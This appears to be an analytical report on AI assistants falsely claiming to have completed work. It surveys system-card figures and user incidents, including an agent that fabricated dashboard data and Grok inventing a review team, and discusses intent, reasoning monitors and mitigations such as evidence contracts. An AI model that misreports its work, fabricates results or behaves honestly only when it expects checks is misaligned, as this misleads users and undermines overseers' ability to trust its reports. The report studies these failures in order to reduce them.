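Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. His best evidence is that the models tended to skip parts that were difficult and that a program could not easily verify, where a grader would be least likely to notice the gaps. He also suspects that training may have penalised long attempts, or failed those that ran out of room, and so rewarded stopping early.

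He presents all this as speculation. He had no access to Anthropic's training records, his tasks were unusually hard, and he notes that some of the failures could reflect a lack of ability. A model might skip parts of a task just because they are difficult. A developer could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and letting the grader see the full transcript for only one of them.

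Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year. Smyth and colleagues later found that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, still misreported most of the reviews it left incomplete. Their tasks differed from his, so this finding doesn't show how much models had improved.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish much of their own evidence in system cards, which report on the testing of a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 may repeat its subagents' claims without checking them, so a user can receive a false report that came from a subagent.

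The published summaries of these cards suggest large differences between models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on one card, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Another commentary on the same card, *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), describes Anthropic's review of 886 real sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5. The review found six recurring kinds of failure, including presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reports that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than previous models, but is also less honest when instructions push it to assert something false.

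OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in coding work, and usually rates it as low in severity. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged this, the model found that the script had been given the expected answer and that the calculation had never produced it.

To estimate how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary chats, OpenAI had it write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. It misrepresented whether work was complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared many kinds of behaviour without adjusting for the greater risk of a chance result. It also found that simulated rates typically differed from those in real use by a factor of about 1.5.

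The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes a test called Coding Deception, which counts misleading statements in a model's final report on a coding task. These include false claims about completed actions, access to tools, checks and work continuing in the background, which is close to this report's definition of a false completion claim. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements about four times as often as Astra.

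| Model | What the testers counted | Where they looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Misrepresented completion of work | Simulated ChatGPT replies | About 30% less than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Misleading final reports | Coding tasks chosen to provoke them | About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |
| GPT-6 Astra | All kinds of low-severity misbehaviour | 54,218 simulated coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 13.62% of tasks, compared with 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
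| Claude Fable 5 | Dishonest code summaries | Anthropic's own test | 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Misleading reports of file reviews | The 100 runs by Smyth and colleagues | 40% |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking models. Fable 5 scored 4.6% on one test and 40% on another because the tests used different tasks and definitions. Some of OpenAI's results are only ratios, which show that one model did better than another but not how often either misled anyone. OpenAI also ran the Coding Deception test without a standard instruction that it uses in its products to discourage this behaviour, and it warns that the rates will not match those in normal use.

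Overclaiming can also be common even when the published rate of misbehaviour is low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* highlights the longest bar, about 0.25% of tasks, in OpenAI's chart of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour on its employees' coding tasks. That chart focuses on serious cases, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI usually rates overclaiming as low in severity, so most false reports would not appear in it.

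Some of the fall in low-severity flags for Astra could be due to misbehaviour going undetected. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in these tasks by having a monitor judge the model's private reasoning, and it reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. This concern applies less to the Coding Deception result, because that test is based on what the model told the user.

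### Whether this is lying

Journalists often describe false completion claims in human terms. Nolan (2026) writes in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that some agents "appear to be lying about their work". Calling a statement a lie normally implies that the speaker knew it was false and meant someone to believe it.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, went further and used the word "scheming". It collected posts on X in which users described AI systems deceiving or disobeying them. According to Common Dreams, a news site, the centre found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and the rate rose almost fivefold over that period. Some agents had pretended to finish tasks that they could not do. The researchers called most incidents low-stakes but warned that they could be early signs of more dangerous behaviour.

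In one incident, a coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly told a user that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard when it had not. It then invented data that made the dashboard look fixed. When the user confronted it, it replied that it hadn't thought of this as lying and said, "I was rushing to fix the feed so you'd stop being angry."

In another case, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user for months that people were reviewing the user's edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. It gave ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, but nobody was reviewing the edits. When challenged, Grok admitted to a sustained misrepresentation.

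Posts like these can show that a user received a false claim, especially if they include screenshots and the user checked the result. Like the forum threads about undelivered work, they can't show how common such claims are. The fivefold rise may partly reflect more people using agents or learning to report this kind of behaviour. Readers also can't tell from a screenshot of a false statement whether the model was following a plan or producing a likely next sentence.

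Other researchers leave intent out of their definitions. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaims from scheming. Researchers usually study scheming by giving a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide, but Smyth and colleagues gave their agents neither. Their evidence can show that a report was false and that the agent had the information to write a true one, but it doesn't rule out intent, which they did not try to measure.

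When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not, so the information was evidently available to it when it wrote the misleading report. But he had not seen an Anthropic model tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and he suspects that the misleading reports come mostly from learned habits and made-up justifications.

Models' private reasoning also gives mixed evidence about whether their false reports are deliberate. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks with unreliable tools. GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes, which looks like a decision to mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned in its reasoning to be open about the problem, then presented unchecked work as complete in its final reply. It also promised background work much less often than GPT-5.5,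 and in the few cases where it did, its reasoning often included a plan to avoid such promises. It is hard to call these false statements lies in the usual sense, since they contradicted the only plan the model had written down.

A model's later explanation of its behavior is even weaker evidence. CofounderGPT's user had already been angry with it, so it could write a plausible excuse about wanting the anger to stop by drawing on the conversation and on what it had learned from how people talk. Greenblatt had a similar exchange with Opus 4.5, which had blamed nonexistent "time constraints". When he questioned it, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He doubts that the model understands its own workings well enough for this answer to be much better evidence than another model's reading of the same transcript.

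Grok's admission has the same weakness. We know its earlier statements were false because the review system does not exist, but the word "misrepresentation" in its apology does not explain why it made them. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, partly blames the companies, which he accuses of overstating what their systems can do and designing them to seem human. A user who expects a chatbot to behave like a colleague is more likely to believe that it has a review team.

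The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer to testing intent than any of these accounts, because it changed what a model believed and measured what the model then did. A developer could use the same method to study false reports of finished work in a released model, and the result would help in choosing a fix. If the model overclaims out of a simple habit learned from careless grading, better grading should weaken the habit. Højmark and colleagues warn that if the model instead adjusts its honesty to what it thinks a grader rewards, further training may only correct its beliefs about particular situations. The model could then report truthfully only when it expects someone to check.

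## Getting an assistant to report its work truthfully

Users can change only their own messages. Developers can also change the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message), check replies before anyone reads them, and use other software to report certain facts. Two preprints from 2026 measure how much some of these changes help.

### Three fixes for empty promises

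Tang and colleagues tested three fixes on the four small models in their study of empty commitments.

The easiest fix is to add a few facts, without advice, to the system prompt. For an assistant without tools, these facts are that it runs only when the user sends a message, forgets past conversations and cannot contact anyone.

The second fix, a "capability card", also gives instructions. The card for an assistant with a scheduler tells it to call the scheduling tool immediately if the user wants something done later. The assistant must never promise a later action it has not scheduled, or say an action is done unless a tool has confirmed it. If no tool can do the job, the assistant must say so.

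The third fix checks each finished reply and leaves the prompt unchanged. If the checker finds an empty commitment, an unanchored promise or a false action claim, the model that wrote the reply has to rewrite it before the user sees it.

The table shows the results for two of the five setups. Some of the rates come from adding the reported changes to the starting rates.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusals, with a scheduler |
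|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

When the assistant had no tools, the facts cut failures by 20.9 percentage points, the card by 40.6 and rewriting by 42.5. None of the three could cause over-refusal in this setting, because the assistant could not have carried out any of the requests. When it had a scheduler, the facts made no difference to failures, while rewriting cut them by 12.5 points.

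It is doubtful that the card is worth using for an assistant with a scheduler. Such an assistant could fully serve 193 of the 293 test requests. If we apply the pooled rates to the full set, the card prevents about 13 failures but adds about 17 needless refusals. A needless refusal usually does less harm than a false promise, since the user knows to set an alarm elsewhere, but a company that paid for a scheduler would want customers to be able to use it.

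The type of request also matters. For requests to deliver something later, the facts cut failures without tools from 47% to 18%, and each of the other two fixes cut them to 2%. Requests to remember something were more stubborn. They failed 82% of the time with no fix, 56% with the facts, 28% with the card and 14% after rewriting. (These figures include the customer-support role.)

Rewriting looks best in the table, but the same checker chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results. If it missed a failure, nobody rewrote that reply and the failure did not count against the method. The checker also sent back 1,711 of 5,860 replies, and some of those were probably fine because it tends to raise false alarms.

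The checker ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, so a company that chose a small model to save money would also have to pay for a much larger one to read every reply. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely failed, and when it was given the facts, its failure rate without tools fell to 1.7%. The company might do about as well by having the larger model write the replies.

### Why the reminder may still not exist

A user who asks for a reminder wants to get one, so an honest reply that no reminder was set is only second best. None of the three fixes made the models more likely to use the scheduler when they promised something.

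The paragraph of facts explains when a model will run, but it includes no instruction to call a tool. With this paragraph, the share of promises made without the necessary call may have risen, though the change was within the range of chance. The card does include an instruction to make the call, yet that share barely changed. The models followed the card's prohibitions more readily than this instruction, and they declined to set some reminders they could have set. Rewriting a reply changes only its text, so it cannot add a missing tool call. It can replace "I'll remind you at 9 am" with an admission that no reminder exists, but the user then has to set one.

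How often a model uses a tool seems to depend heavily on the model. With a scheduler and no fix, Llama 3.1 8B backed 77.1% of its replies with a scheduling call, compared with 45% to 49% for the other three models. Without tools, Llama had failed in half of its replies. A scheduler makes a model that agrees to everything fairly useful instead of a liability, so a company should test a model with the tools it will actually have.

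Another possible fix, which Tang and colleagues did not test, is to have the model make the missing call when the checker finds an unanchored promise. This would address the user's request, but the model might guess a missing detail, such as the time, and set the wrong reminder.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has rules for agents that bear on reports of work. These rules are from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since replaced. An agent and its user should agree on a scope, meaning what the agent may do and at what cost. If the agent cannot finish the task within that scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval to go further. The document also lists clear documentation of completed actions as a precaution for steps that are hard to undo.

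It asks for the scope to be saved in a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools and the latest time the agent may act. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. Software could use such a record to catch some empty promises, such as when an agent promises a file for 6 pm but its permission ends at 5 pm.

OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec on 18 August 2026, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. But a written rule is weak evidence of how a model will behave in any particular reply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly".

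A system prompt has a more direct effect, because the model receives it with every conversation. *GPT-5*, a page on the software documentation site Mintlify, reproduces what is supposed to be ChatGPT's system prompt from August 2025. The prompt describes ChatGPT as "incapable of performing work asynchronously" and includes instructions not to ask users to wait or estimate how long future work will take. This is very close to the capability card for an assistant without tools.

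OpenAI did not publish that text. Users extracted it from ChatGPT, and a model can invent a system prompt. TechBriefly's *GPT-5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) covers another supposed GPT-5 prompt from the same month. It reports that users of the forum Hacker News doubted whether that prompt was real and whether others could reproduce it, and that some suggested it might be a decoy.

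Even if the text is genuine, its rule suits only some products. ChatGPT can now run scheduled tasks, so last year's instruction might lead it to say it can't. Developers who use a capability card therefore have to update it whenever the tools change.

### Asking for evidence in the report

The fixes for promises do not address an agent that tries to do the job, gets an error and reports success anyway. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied that moment separately from the rest of the job.

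The researchers wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, 20 for each of five kinds of failure: a page that would not load, a missing attachment, code that crashed, a denied permission and out-of-date data. The model received the user's request and a fixed record of the failure, and only had to write the reply, without choosing or running any tool. The researchers had decided in advance what evidence a truthful claim of success would need, and the record never contained it.

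Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second set told the model not to claim that it had seen, checked or completed anything without support, and to state the limitation and a next step. The third, called an evidence contract, required four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People then labelled all 3,600 replies.

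| Result | Baseline | Instruction to be open | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful replies | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

A useful reply could ask the user to upload the missing file again. A reply labeled useful could still contain false statements. At baseline, 28.3% of replies contained invented details and 74.9% were labeled useful. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 3% of the replies were labeled useful despite containing an invented detail.

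The instruction to be open worked much better on some models than on others. The rate of false claims fell from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the contract, the rate was 2% or lower for every model.

Most of the baseline failures came from particular kinds of request. A fifth of the tasks forced the model to choose between given answers, and another fifth pressed it to hide the failure. The first three models tested made false claims on 85% of the forced-choice tasks, which accounts for about 17 points of their 28.5% average. The rate was close to zero when requests were neutral or only urgent. Someone who asks an ordinary question after a visible error should therefore expect far fewer false claims than the rates in the table suggest, as long as "I couldn't open it" is an acceptable answer.

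The study's largest gap is that every tool failed. An assistant that always reported failure would have made no false claims, so we can't tell how often the contract would lead a model to doubt work it had finished. Zhu and colleagues say that tests with working tools are needed.

They also changed the wording, the rules and the layout together, so the four labels may matter less than the stricter orders that came with them. The people who labelled the replies could often recognise the contract from its format, and the study reports no second set of labels to check theirs. The tasks were invented, mostly had one step, and did not cover partial success, such as uploading three of five files.

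Most importantly, the model had information about the failure. An agent that skips nine contracts without getting an error may have nothing to prompt it to write a limitation. The model also writes the evidence field itself. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, a structured self-report repeated the answer beside it. The reporting contract may have done better because it governed the answer itself, but it still did not check the answer against anything.

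### Letting the software report what it did

Because the application around the model runs the tools, it can record whether a save succeeded, along with the file's name and size.

A developer could use this to have the application, rather than the model, announce that a file is ready. Suppose a user asks for a report as a Word document. Once the storage system confirms that the file exists, the application displays a box with the filename, size and download button, all taken from that confirmation. If the model writes "I've attached the report" but the storage system has not confirmed the file, the user sees no box, and the application can add a notice that no file was created.

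Some products partly work this way already. The table of changes in Google AI Studio and the Scheduled page in ChatGPT both show information from outside the model's reply. But a user can be misled if the model can also type its own link or "Saved" in a similar style. Developers should make the boxes look different from anything the model can write, and tell users to look for them.

An assistant should report that an action succeeded only after the tool's result confirms it, because a request can still fail. Normally the model waits for the result of a tool call before it continues. With the tools described in OpenAI's developer guide *Async tool calling*, the model can continue without waiting, so it could write that a file is saved while the application is still trying to save it.

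Tang and colleagues' checker instead lets the model write freely, then compares its promises with its tool calls. When the checker and the human annotators had found the same promise, they agreed 98% of the time on whether the necessary tool call was there, but they agreed on the overall verdict for a reply only 77% of the time. Most of the disagreement came from interpreting the model's sentences. This suggests that a direct announcement, such as a file box, may be more reliable because it needs no interpretation.

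The same idea could help with long reviews. A product could count the files that reached the agent, as Smyth and colleagues did, and print "text received from 31 of 40 contracts" above the agent's report. The user would then see that a claim to have read all 40 was false.

Developers would have to build this interface separately for each kind of action and keep it working as their tools change. It would also cover only events that leave a record. Software can count 552 paragraphs where there should be 600, but it can't log any event that would confirm the claim "I checked the argument carefully." Neither of the two preprints tested such an interface, so how much it would help users is unknown.

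### An instruction to paste

Someone using an ordinary chatbot cannot add a file box, but can borrow parts of the capability card and the evidence contract. The following instruction is for a translation or a document whose paragraphs or sections the user has numbered:

> 1. Do the work in this reply. You cannot continue after it ends, so do not promise anything for later.
> 2. Keep my numbering. If you leave a part out, write its number and "not done".
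> 3. You may deliver part of the job if you tell me what is missing.
> 4. Say that a file is saved only if a tool has confirmed it. If you cannot make the file, put the text in the chat.
> 5. End with these four lines. Status: finished, partly finished or not started. Evidence: the filename, or the first and last numbers completed. Missing: everything you left out. Next step: what I should do now.

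The first line combines a fact with a prohibition because 18% of requests for later delivery still failed when the instructions gave only facts, compared with 2% with the card. The line should be left out in ChatGPT Work or any other product that can keep working after a reply, because it would be false there. A long translation still has to be split into batches.

The second line lets even someone who cannot read the translation see gaps. It is a small request, since all four models in the test with Pali passages returned every passage's ID.

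The third gives the model an acceptable way to report failure, which the forced-choice tasks did not. This permission could also lead a model to stop early, in which case the user can ask for the missing numbers.

The fourth is adapted from the card, which banned claiming an action was complete unless a tool had confirmed it. It also includes a request for the text in the chat as a fallback, so the user still gets it if the file fails.

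The last line is a simplified evidence contract. It requires a filename or paragraph numbers because the user can look those up. "Evidence: I translated the document carefully" would fill the field without showing that the work was done.

Nobody has tested this exact wording. Tang and colleagues put their card in the system prompt, and it may have less effect in a user's message. According to OpenAI's release notes, system and developer instructions outrank the user's. If a shop's system prompt tells its chatbot to promise every customer a call back, the chatbot may do that despite the user's instruction. In a long chat, the user's instruction may also drop out of the context window, so it is worth pasting again with each new batch.

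The instruction cannot give the assistant a tool it lacks, keep a download link from expiring, or reveal a sentence dropped from the middle of paragraph 212. A model can also fill in all four closing lines falsely. Greenblatt required his agent to write a sentence confirming that the work was complete, and it sometimes did so when the work was unfinished. If the reply ends "Status: finished. Evidence: paragraphs 201 to 225", the user should still check that all 25 numbered paragraphs are there and compare a few of the shorter ones with the original.
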